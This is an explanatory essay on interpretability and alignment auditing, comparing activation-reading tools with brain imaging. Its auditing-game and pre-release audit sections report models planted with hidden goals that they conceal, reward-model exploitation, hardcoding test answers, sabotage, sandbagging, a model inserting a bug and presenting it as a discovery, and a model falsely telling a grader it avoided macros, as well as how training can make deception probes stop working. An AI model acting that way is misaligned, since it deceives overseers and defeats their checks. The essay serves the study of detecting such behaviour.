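Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. For example, papers described a circuit found by patching as "the circuit", although another circuit might also suffice. The proportion depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", so it's better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

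They also argue that average patching results can't show that a component was necessary in a particular run. This is right, but the remedy can be simpler than they suggest. A researcher can rerun the same network on the same prompt without the component, which a doctor can't do with a patient. The hard part is deciding what counts as removing the component and what else to hold fixed, because zeroing it, replacing it with an average and freezing the backup heads could all give different answers.

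Another view, associated with Nanda's team, is that success on a well-chosen practical task is enough to validate a method. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on others. They point to the sparse-feature probes that did poorly on unfamiliar data. Their standard still depends on the method's purpose. Classifying an activation may require much less certainty about its exact features than editing a single fact does.

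### When the test changes the computation

Holding the rest of the network fixed matters because the network may react to the intervention. Kang and colleagues at Brown University studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers. A typical chain of thought for 111 + 435 contains the steps "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They changed the second step to begin with 611. If the model relies on that written number, it should continue with 641 instead of 541.

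The model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average across five steps in 256 such chains. Even when it just had to copy the final sum, it followed the alteration only about half the time. This suggests that it often already had the answer and didn't need the text.

The researchers then tested whether the model was detecting the error and avoiding it. They recorded where the model attended in 20 unaltered problems and imposed those attention patterns on the altered ones. On the second addition, this raised the rate at which the model followed the altered number from 21.1% to 73.3%. Imposing attention patterns from other altered problems gave 14.7%, so freezing attention alone didn't cause the increase. The model apparently attends differently when a written step looks wrong.

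When the researchers changed the number's activation in layers 5 to 19, the model's answer usually changed to match. When they changed it in earlier layers, the model usually kept its original answer, perhaps because later layers could still detect the mismatch and redirect attention. Changes after layer 19 also had little effect, presumably because the model had already computed its answer.

When the researchers let the model continue writing after an error, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 chains they read. In eight, it reasoned from the error but still gave the correct answer. In six, it added a step that made the error harmless, such as turning a mistaken "252 + 500" into "252 + 500 - 325". In the other two, it carried the error through to the end.

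The 73.3% figure doesn't directly measure how much the model relies on its written steps in ordinary use. Imposing attention patterns is another intervention, and it may have disabled an error check that also runs when nothing is wrong. Kang and colleagues also focused on one step of an easy task, and the effect was weaker at most other steps. But the 21.1% figure clearly doesn't measure ordinary reliance either, so tests like Lanham and colleagues', which insert visible mistakes into a chain of thought, may underestimate how much a model depends on reasoning that contains no mistakes.

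## Tests on models with a known secret

Researchers can test these tools against a known answer by training a model to hold a goal or fact that it won't state. Investigators who don't know the secret then try to find it using the model's activations, text, or both. These exercises are called auditing games.

### A model trained to please its grader

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose objective was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. These scores can have biases that the model being trained learns to exploit.

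Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how researchers planted the goal by first training the model on text that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. The model also became more likely to act on the other five, so it had apparently learned a general goal and not just the 47 trained behaviors.

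Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse features, searches of the data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the activations helped apart from the data, though it is often cited as a success for interpretability.

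In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers drew attribution graphs for the same model. They found a feature for the reward-model biases described in the invented documents, and tested it on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 when they formatted each as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, but on only one without that formatting. That one was a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerned poems.

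Suppressing this feature and several related ones made the model less likely to act on biases it had never been trained to act on. One such bias was towards following a poem with a rhyme about the task itself. The probability that the model began such a rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%. Another was towards telling people to call the emergency services whenever the subject was law. After a list of law schools, the model did this in 42% of samples and urged the user to vote in 56%. With the features suppressed, these rates fell to 6% and zero, respectively.

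The features only partly explained the model's tendency to recommend chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", and steering against the features changed this to "vegetables". But most of the support for "Chocolate" in the graph came through routes that didn't involve the features. The model had been trained directly on this bias and seemed to have also learned it as a habit.

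This is good evidence that the planted goal influenced the model in ordinary conversations, but weaker evidence that investigators could have found the goal this way. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they had trained their transcoder on text that included the invented documents.

### Automated investigators

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can play repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that could chat with the target, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the reward-model goal in 13% of runs. It often stuck to its first hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

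Sparse autoencoders helped these agents only when the autoencoder's training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the autoencoder was then little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating training data. They trained a verbaliser and a new sparse autoencoder on general text without the documents, and gave both to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd behaviour exploited errors in reward models.

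Without access to the training data, agents with the verbaliser won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbaliser on the reply and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model biases in general, and it didn't reliably help the agents.

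One weakness of the comparison is that the verbaliser was a copy of the model under investigation, so it may itself have supplied some knowledge of the invented paper, as verbalisers did with made-up facts in Li and colleagues' experiment. A developer auditing its own model would also start from a copy, so the method is a realistic way to find a secret, but the result isn't clear evidence that the secret was in the activations.

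The researchers also used the earlier attribution graphs to choose the layer. Verbalisers trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Searching the right training data also worked well without any internal access. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they often looked up "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. The verbaliser gave them no benefit. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. The verbaliser helped these agents see what the odd behaviours had in common, though it didn't significantly increase the number they found.

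With success rates this low, finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal of this kind, and uses an agent that finds such goals 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one run that finds nothing, the chance is still $0.87/(0.87 + 1) \approx 47\%$.

### Getting a model to finish the sentence

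In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (October 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compared internal and text-only methods of uncovering three simpler secrets. One set of models, based on Gemma 2 9B, gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another, also based on Gemma, answered questions as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. A third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed encoded instructions but wouldn't reveal what they said.

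A small language model served as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with help from one of the methods. The internal methods included the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The most successful text-only method was to write the start of the tested model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. A related method made the tested model write the user's next message instead of its own. Training a model to keep a secret as the assistant may not stop it from revealing the secret when it writes as someone else.

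When the auditor asked about the secret directly, both text-only methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instructions. The internal methods beat a baseline that used only the prompt and reply, but did worse than the text-only methods. Almost no method worked for the secret word, although the text-only methods improved when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

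Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the internal results were weaker because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, in which case the secret may not be in the activations. On ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret, the logit lens and sparse features usually improved the auditor's guesses. The same readings from the original model, before it learned any secret, mostly gave no improvement, so the information came from the secret-keeping model.

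The comparison is slightly uneven because the auditor could obtain a new reply with the text-only methods, but mostly analysed the existing exchange with the internal ones. Writing the start of the model's reply also requires access that many commercial services don't offer, though it doesn't require reading activations.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

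The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
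| Writing the user's message, with automatically varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that someone else began, with automatically varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only text. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

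Much of the text-only tools' advantage came from using a second model to write varied prompts. Without it, the same methods were no better than chat. The internal tools mostly used a fixed set of 50 general prompts, and a version that searched for revealing situations might do better. The results therefore compare particular tools and don't set a limit on what activations can reveal.

Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and eight of 16 with sparse features, which pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two of the text-only tools. In another case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped. Making the model write the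 user's message worked in nearly every run, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

The agent didn't always find the right answer when it had a useful clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the tests' expected answers. Its sparse features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

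Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It also occurs with tools that don't use interpretability. Agents given summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated text-based auditor, found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents that could only chat with the model. The agents with summaries relied on them too much and tested the model less themselves.

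### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

The main objection to these games is that training a model on a narrow set of examples leaves unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations from before and after such training. That agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the network and be harder to read.

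This affected an early draft of Cywiński and colleagues' own study. They had trained the models whose secret was a word or the user's gender on only a few hundred relevant examples. The activations became biased towards the secret, and internal methods worked unrealistically well on the secret word. They then retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated conversations mixed in and got the weaker results above.

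*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that such traces can be hard to interpret. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began to answer ordinary coding questions, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in its middle layers, but they were almost absent from a comparison model. These words were already common after the model had read invented documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat on real tasks. Some of the signal may therefore reflect what the model had read about rather than what it was inclined to do. But the signal grew during reinforcement learning and shrank during later safety training, so the documents don't fully explain it.

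One way to answer the objection is to plant the secrets in different ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. The hardest group of models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On this group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A method that works only on the easier models deserves little confidence.

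The objection also makes the success of text-only methods more impressive, since they did better even on models whose internal traces may have been unusually clear. But planting a secret can also make text-only methods look too good. Models trained on documents describing a behaviour readily continue text in the same style, and letting them do so exposed the behaviour in 82.6% to 86.6% of runs. This might work less well on a model whose hidden goal wasn't planted, because it might never have been trained on a description of that goal.

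Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which text-only access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such a model may have nothing to reveal in an ordinary conversation, and its deliberate errors can look like real mistakes.

Another weakness is that most of these games don't measure how often investigators report a secret that isn't there. Every AuditBench model, for example, had a hidden behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues included innocent models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two versions without this training. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

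The human auditor classified all five models correctly from text alone, with more than 97% confidence for each saboteur and less than 50% suspicion for the innocent models. Petri's summary reports and average scores revealed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the summaries and averages covered thousands of conversations and obscured this evidence. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

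This test was easier than the others because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic. The result shows that careful reading can catch a model that openly misbehaves, and any internal tool should have to do better than careful reading.

### What internal readings added to real audits

Anthropic has used internal readings to audit models before release. Nobody knows in advance what these audits should find, so the evidence is mostly cases where a reading suggested an explanation that researchers could then check.

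Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored results from its tools. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Output from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbaliser suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. The output also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

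In a similar case, the Jacobian lens listed "hiding" before the calculator had returned its wrong answer. The prompt stated that the model's tool calls were private, which would explain the word, but someone looking for bad intentions could easily have taken it as evidence of a plan.

Other readings made the behaviour look worse. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, was told to complete a programming task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The verbaliser described the line as a way to mislead a grader. In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared in the lens's list as the model wrote "add", before its text had mentioned any deception.

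In each of these cases, a careful reader could have found the misbehaviour in the transcript, such as the false line in the code or the conflict between 491 and 492. The internal readings gave evidence of why the model acted as it did, which matters when deciding whether to treat an error as a mistake or a deception. They added more when the text gave little sign of the problem, as with the model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested, or when they led to a cause outside the transcript, as with the mistranslated training data behind the replies in Russian.

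The researchers also tested whether an AI agent could use these readings without a person to interpret them. The agent received six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and had to judge 18 claims about what the model had represented. An agent with the Jacobian lens did about as well as one with a verbaliser on four of the transcripts. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10, while the agent with the verbaliser scored 10.0 and 9.9. The agent with the Jacobian lens did slightly better overall than one with sparse features.

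The answers came from the earlier verbaliser study, so the test favoured the verbaliser. One claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The lens showed no Russian words that early, so its agent rejected the claim and lost points. The lens read only one layer, though, and might have found them in other layers. The comparison also had no agent that worked from the transcript alone, so it can't show how much any of the three tools revealed beyond the transcript.

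Compute limits how widely auditors can use verbalisers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. So auditors have to choose passages, usually ones where the text already looked odd. In the calculator case, automated tests of the model's behaviour had found the problem first.

Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that external auditors generally had only text access to models before release. An auditor with only text access can repeat a developer's prompts but has to trust the developer's account of the model's activations.

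## How far interpretability resembles brain scanning

People who build tools for reading activations often compare them to brain scanners. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the goal as an MRI precise enough to reveal fully how a model works. He imagines a check-up that would very probably catch problems such as lying, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. A developer would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, much as a doctor repeats an MRI after treatment. Amodei bet strongly that the field would reach this goal within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The auditing games suggest that this is still some way off.

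A structural MRI scan shows anatomy, such as a tumour. A functional scan (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen while someone does a task, and researchers try to infer from these what the brain is doing. Amodei's check-up is modelled on the structural scan, but reading intentions from activations is closer to fMRI, which has a much more troubled record. Radiologists can recognise a tumour because surgery and biopsies have confirmed many earlier ones, but there is no such collection of confirmed deceptive intentions in language models.

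### People misreport their reasons too

Interpretability resembles brain imaging in that both look for the process behind a report. People's reports about their own reasons can be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and when asked about position, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

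Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected give more striking examples. In a well-known case, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controlled speech, and a snow scene to the right. The patient's right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and the left hand to a shovel. When asked why, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, so it made up a reason that fitted what it had seen. Psychologists call this confabulation.

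In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) connect such cases with Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59. They think people can genuinely introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step computations. If models are similar, they should describe the intermediate results of a long calculation more accurately than they describe how they do a single addition. The evidence so far fits this, though Dehaene and Naccache say the parallel isn't yet well documented.

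Claude's false report may also resemble the patient's partly because Claude copied a human explanation. It learned to write about carrying the 1 from text in which people explain sums, whereas the patient had no ready-made explanation for the shovel and had to invent one. Similar false reports can therefore have different causes, and a theory of human confabulation won't necessarily predict when a model will give a false report.

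### What is easier, and what is harder

A network is far easier to record than a brain. An fMRI scanner measures blood oxygen, which lags behind the activity of neurons by seconds, and each small block of its image averages over a huge number of neurons. Someone with a network's weights can record every activation exactly. They can rerun a prompt with one word changed, and the first run won't affect the second, as fatigue or memory could in a person. They can also change any activation and watch the effect. Dehaene and Naccache call swapping one concept for another inside Claude an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

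Neuroscientists know roughly where to find the visual cortex in a new patient, and that it receives signals from the eyes. Interpretability researchers who have found the direction that represents Texas in one language model don't know where to find it in the next, so they have to search again whenever a developer trains a new model. Neuroscientists can also learn about human vision from monkeys, because humans and monkeys inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor. Language models share an architecture and a lot of training text, which may well lead to similar features, but they have no comparable ancestry that would make one model a reliable guide to another.

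Interpretability and brain scanning also differ in their units of analysis. A scanner divides the brain into a grid of small blocks, called voxels, whose positions don't depend on what the person is thinking. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the activations it is supposed to explain, and another training run can produce different features. Errors in a feature study can therefore come from the choice of units as well as from the measurement, which makes some of the old mistakes in brain imaging easier to repeat.

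### Many tests and a dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known demonstration of one such mistake. The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. They then tested each of 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photograph and rest periods. At a threshold of $p < 0.001$, 16 voxels passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

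A threshold of 0.001 sounds strict, but it applies to each test separately. If a researcher runs 10,000 tests and there is no real effect anywhere, the expected number of false alarms is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10 .$$

If 10,000 independent tests each have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or more than 99.99%. The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests, so keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires $p < 0.05/10{,}000 = 0.000005$ for each test. A less strict correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. If 40 of the 10,000 tests pass at 0.001, about ten of them are probably false, which may be acceptable in a first search but not in a final claim. Bennett and colleagues applied both kinds of correction to the salmon data, and no voxel passed either, even at much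 looser thresholds.

Bennett and colleagues were criticising the common practice of reporting fMRI results without correcting for multiple tests. In the journal version of their paper, they surveyed fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008 and found that between 60% and 75% of the studies in each journal had made the correction, but only nine of 42 at a conference poster session had. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (2018) found that many studies still did not adequately control false positives, with little change since the early 2010s.

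*Go Figure* (2025), a paper on how neuroscientists present their images, argues that the salmon study showed only what happens without a correction. People often cite the study as proof that fMRI doesn't work, which the paper attributes to the study's only figure, which shows the false activity but not the blank result after correction. The paper also warns about hiding everything below a threshold. When about 70 teams analysed the same fMRI data, their yes-or-no conclusions often disagreed, but many of their full maps were strongly correlated. Similarly, two lists of a model's ten most active features may look different only because a feature ranked ninth in one case and eleventh in the other.

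Interpretability researchers run many more tests than the salmon team did. Testing all 30 million features of the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku at $p < 0.001$ would give about 30,000 false alarms if none had a real effect. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues report a direct counterpart of the salmon experiment. They replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple tests, several summary measures of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive.

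A November 2026 revision of the paper calls this the easy case, because correcting for the number of tests would remove the false positive. The revision uses "dead salmon" for any full analysis that still returns an explanation when the system is known to lack the relevant mechanism. The harder cases are results that are far above chance but no better than a random network would give.

To look for these, they trained probes on the real BERT and on 100 copies with new random weights. The test counts how many random copies do at least as well as the real network:

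$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random copies}} .$$

If three of the 100 random copies match the real network, $p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. Probes that classified reviews as positive or negative beat guessing at every layer of the real BERT, but the researchers could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, they could distinguish probes on the real network from probes on random copies only at the middle layers.

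BERT's other layers may still contain the information, since even a random network passes on which words it received. In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The vectors for the place names already explained about 45% of the variation before the first layer. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the model seems to compute something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

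A probe can find real information in a network's later layers that was already present in the input words. Crediting those layers with producing it is a mistake. Correcting for multiple comparisons, as the dead salmon fMRI study recommended, can't fix this error because the probe's finding isn't a false positive.

### Inferring a thought from an activation

Suppose an fMRI study finds that a brain region becomes active when people feel disgust. Researchers later find the same region active while people look at a politician, and conclude that these people felt disgust. The first study measured how often the region is active when people feel disgust, but the conclusion depends on how often people feel disgust when the region is active. That also depends on everything else that activates the region. Russell Poldrack named this problem reverse inference in 2006.

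Suppose the region is active in 80% of cases with the process and 40% without it, and that before the scan the process is as likely as not. After finding activity, the probability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.8}{1.2} \approx 67\% .$$

Using a database of published experiments, Poldrack found that activity in Broca's area, a region that textbooks associate with language, raised the probability that a task involved language from 50% to about 69%. This is some evidence about what a person is doing, but far too little to read a thought.

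Now take a feature labelled "deception" that is active in 80% of a model's deceptive replies and 40% of its honest ones. An auditor who starts at even odds again ends at 67%. But deception is probably much rarer than that in ordinary use. If one reply in a hundred is deceptive, the probability after the feature becomes active is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.4} \approx 2\% .$$

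Even if the feature were active in only 1% of honest replies, the figure would rise only to about 45%. An honest model may represent deception because it is writing a crime story, explaining how a fraud works or assessing whether a user is lying to it. In the calculator test, Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested "hiding", probably because the prompt had described the tool calls as private.

A feature's label can mislead because it usually comes from the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Those texts don't show how often the feature is active in ordinary conversations, or whether the model is deceiving anyone when the feature is active.

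Researchers can measure part of this much more easily in a model than in a brain. They can run a million ordinary conversations and count how often the feature is active. They can also suppress it and check whether the model becomes more honest. The 80% is harder to obtain because it requires a set of replies known to be deceptive. Smith and colleagues argued, in the case of deception probes, that researchers lack such a set.

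### Lie detection by scan

Neuroscientists have already tried to detect lies by measuring brain activity. In 2005 Andrew Kozel and colleagues had volunteers take either a ring or a watch from a drawer, then deny in a scanner that they had taken either one. The researchers used the scans to correctly identify the stolen object for 90% of the volunteers in a second group, who had not been used to develop the method. At least two companies soon sold such tests.

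One of them, Cephos, scanned a psychologist in Tennessee whom prosecutors had accused of defrauding government health programmes. One scan suggested truthfulness and another suggested deception. The company's head attributed the second result to tiredness and ran a third scan, which suggested truthfulness. In *United States v. Semrau*, the trial court excluded the results in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2012. Nobody knew the method's error rate for lies told outside the laboratory with serious consequences, and experts had not generally accepted the method. The company's head also conceded that the scans couldn't show whether any particular answer was true. In another 2010 case, a New York judge excluded a Cephos scan because deciding whom to believe was the jury's job.

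Deception probes have much the same problems as lie detection by brain scan. Researchers train the probes mostly on lies they have told a model to write, and Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe that does very well on one set of lies can do worse than chance on another. Even a probe with a good average score can be wrong about a single reply. Unlike a person, a network doesn't get tired, and repeating a run gives the same activations. But an auditor could still try different layers, thresholds or prompt wordings until the result looked right, and would need to report how many they had tried.

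People can also defeat a scan on purpose. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues found that a test which had detected every liar detected only 33% once the liars made tiny, hidden finger and toe movements in response to certain questions. A language model might learn something similar without planning to. If a developer rewards a model for scoring low on a deception probe, training can make the model more honest or just change how it represents deception. Amodei therefore compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training so they can check what a model has learned. Training directly on internal readings would stop them from being an independent check, and even using them repeatedly to adjust training makes them less independent. Medical scans for tumours don't have this problem, because tumours don't adapt to the scans.

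### A microprocessor with every transistor recorded

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether better data would solve most of these problems. They chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, which engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of a nearly identical chip with 3,510 transistors, in which they could record everything, and ran three early video games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

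They first damaged one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while damaging any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Another 186 transistors each stopped only one game when damaged, which could lead a careless researcher to conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*. But the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that a particular game may or may not need at that moment.

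The other methods produced equally brain-like results:

- Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, as neurons in the visual system do. None of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting the brightness.
- Averaging the activity over regions of the chip, roughly as fMRI does, gave rhythms like those of a brain. They were by-products of the computation.
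- A method for inferring which region influences which found some real connections. It also linked two independent parts of the chip in one game and missed an obvious influence in another.
- Compressing all the activity into six patterns recovered the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes.

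Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found structure in the chip but did not come close to what an electrical engineering student learns about it. They took their inspiration from Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay on how a biologist would try to fix a radio. Brown (2014) had also used that essay, in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, to argue for theories of mechanism.

There are good objections to generalizing from this. A brain is massively parallel and can often compensate for damage, whereas a small processor has little redundancy. The games are also programs that the chip reads from memory, so nobody should expect to find a part for *Donkey Kong* in the chip. A language model is different because training stores information about Texas in its weights. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* questions the standard of success. Engineers explain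 a processor as a hierarchy of modules, but nobody knows whether a brain or a language model has such a hierarchy.

The experiments were also rather crude, as Jonas and Kording admit. They started up the games but never played them. They say that damaging transistors would have revealed much more if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip ran, and that knowing about adders would have let them search for one.

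Interpretability researchers can both record a network's activations and intervene on them. Ameisen and colleagues' study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is much closer to the experiment Jonas and Kording wanted than to the one they ran on a microprocessor. The microprocessor study is still strong evidence that recording every activation and looking for patterns will not be enough. A sparse feature that tracks a familiar concept could be as misleading as the transistors whose activity tracked pixel brightness but did not directly control it.

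### Claude and the global workspace

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the global neuronal workspace, one of the main theories of consciousness. According to this theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing without awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to many systems at once, including speech. The theory inspired the Anthropic study of the J-space, the small part of Claude's activations that the Jacobian lens translates into words. Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary after several rounds of discussion with the study's team, some of which led to new experiments.

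They accept a long list of similarities. Like the brain's workspace, the J-space is small, many parts of the network read from it and write to it, and flexible reasoning depends on it while routine work does not. They also list the model's ability to report what is in the J-space, but that shouldn't count as a discovery, since the lens looks for words the model is disposed to say. The link between those words and flexible reasoning is much more impressive, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee it.

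Two of the tests they proposed gave results that fit the theory. People seem to need awareness to learn a connection between two events separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic adapted this for Claude using word sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that "violin" might always lead to "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

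In the second test, Claude had to name either the country a passage hinted at or a different one. One passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. When the researchers removed the direction for the hinted country from the earlier J-space layers, Claude could still name that country, but when asked for a different one, it named the hinted country about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back an automatic response.

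Dehaene and Naccache are more cautious about how things enter the workspace. In the brain, a stimulus that reaches awareness sets off a sudden, widespread burst of activity, which they call ignition, while a slightly weaker one fades away. Later analyses by the Anthropic team found that Claude's layers do settle abruptly on one reading of an ambiguous input. Dehaene and Naccache still want to see the test they would use on people, gradually strengthening a stimulus and checking for a sudden jump. The workspaces may also differ in capacity. The J-space can hold about 25 words at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though the 25 words seem to belong to only about six separate ideas.

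The physical arrangement also differs. The theory predicts that the brain's workspace relies on particular neurons with long connections, so a neuroscientist can hope to find it by looking in the right place. Claude's J-space has no units of its own. It uses directions in the same activations that carry everything else, so isolating it takes a mathematical method.

Dehaene and Naccache also stress what Claude lacks, including a body and lasting memories of its conversations. They think it has many of the ingredients of consciousness but probably no sense of a continuous self. The theory is their own, so they are not neutral judges of how well it fits, and other theories might fit the same results. Nanda describes much the same findings as a working memory, without referring to consciousness.

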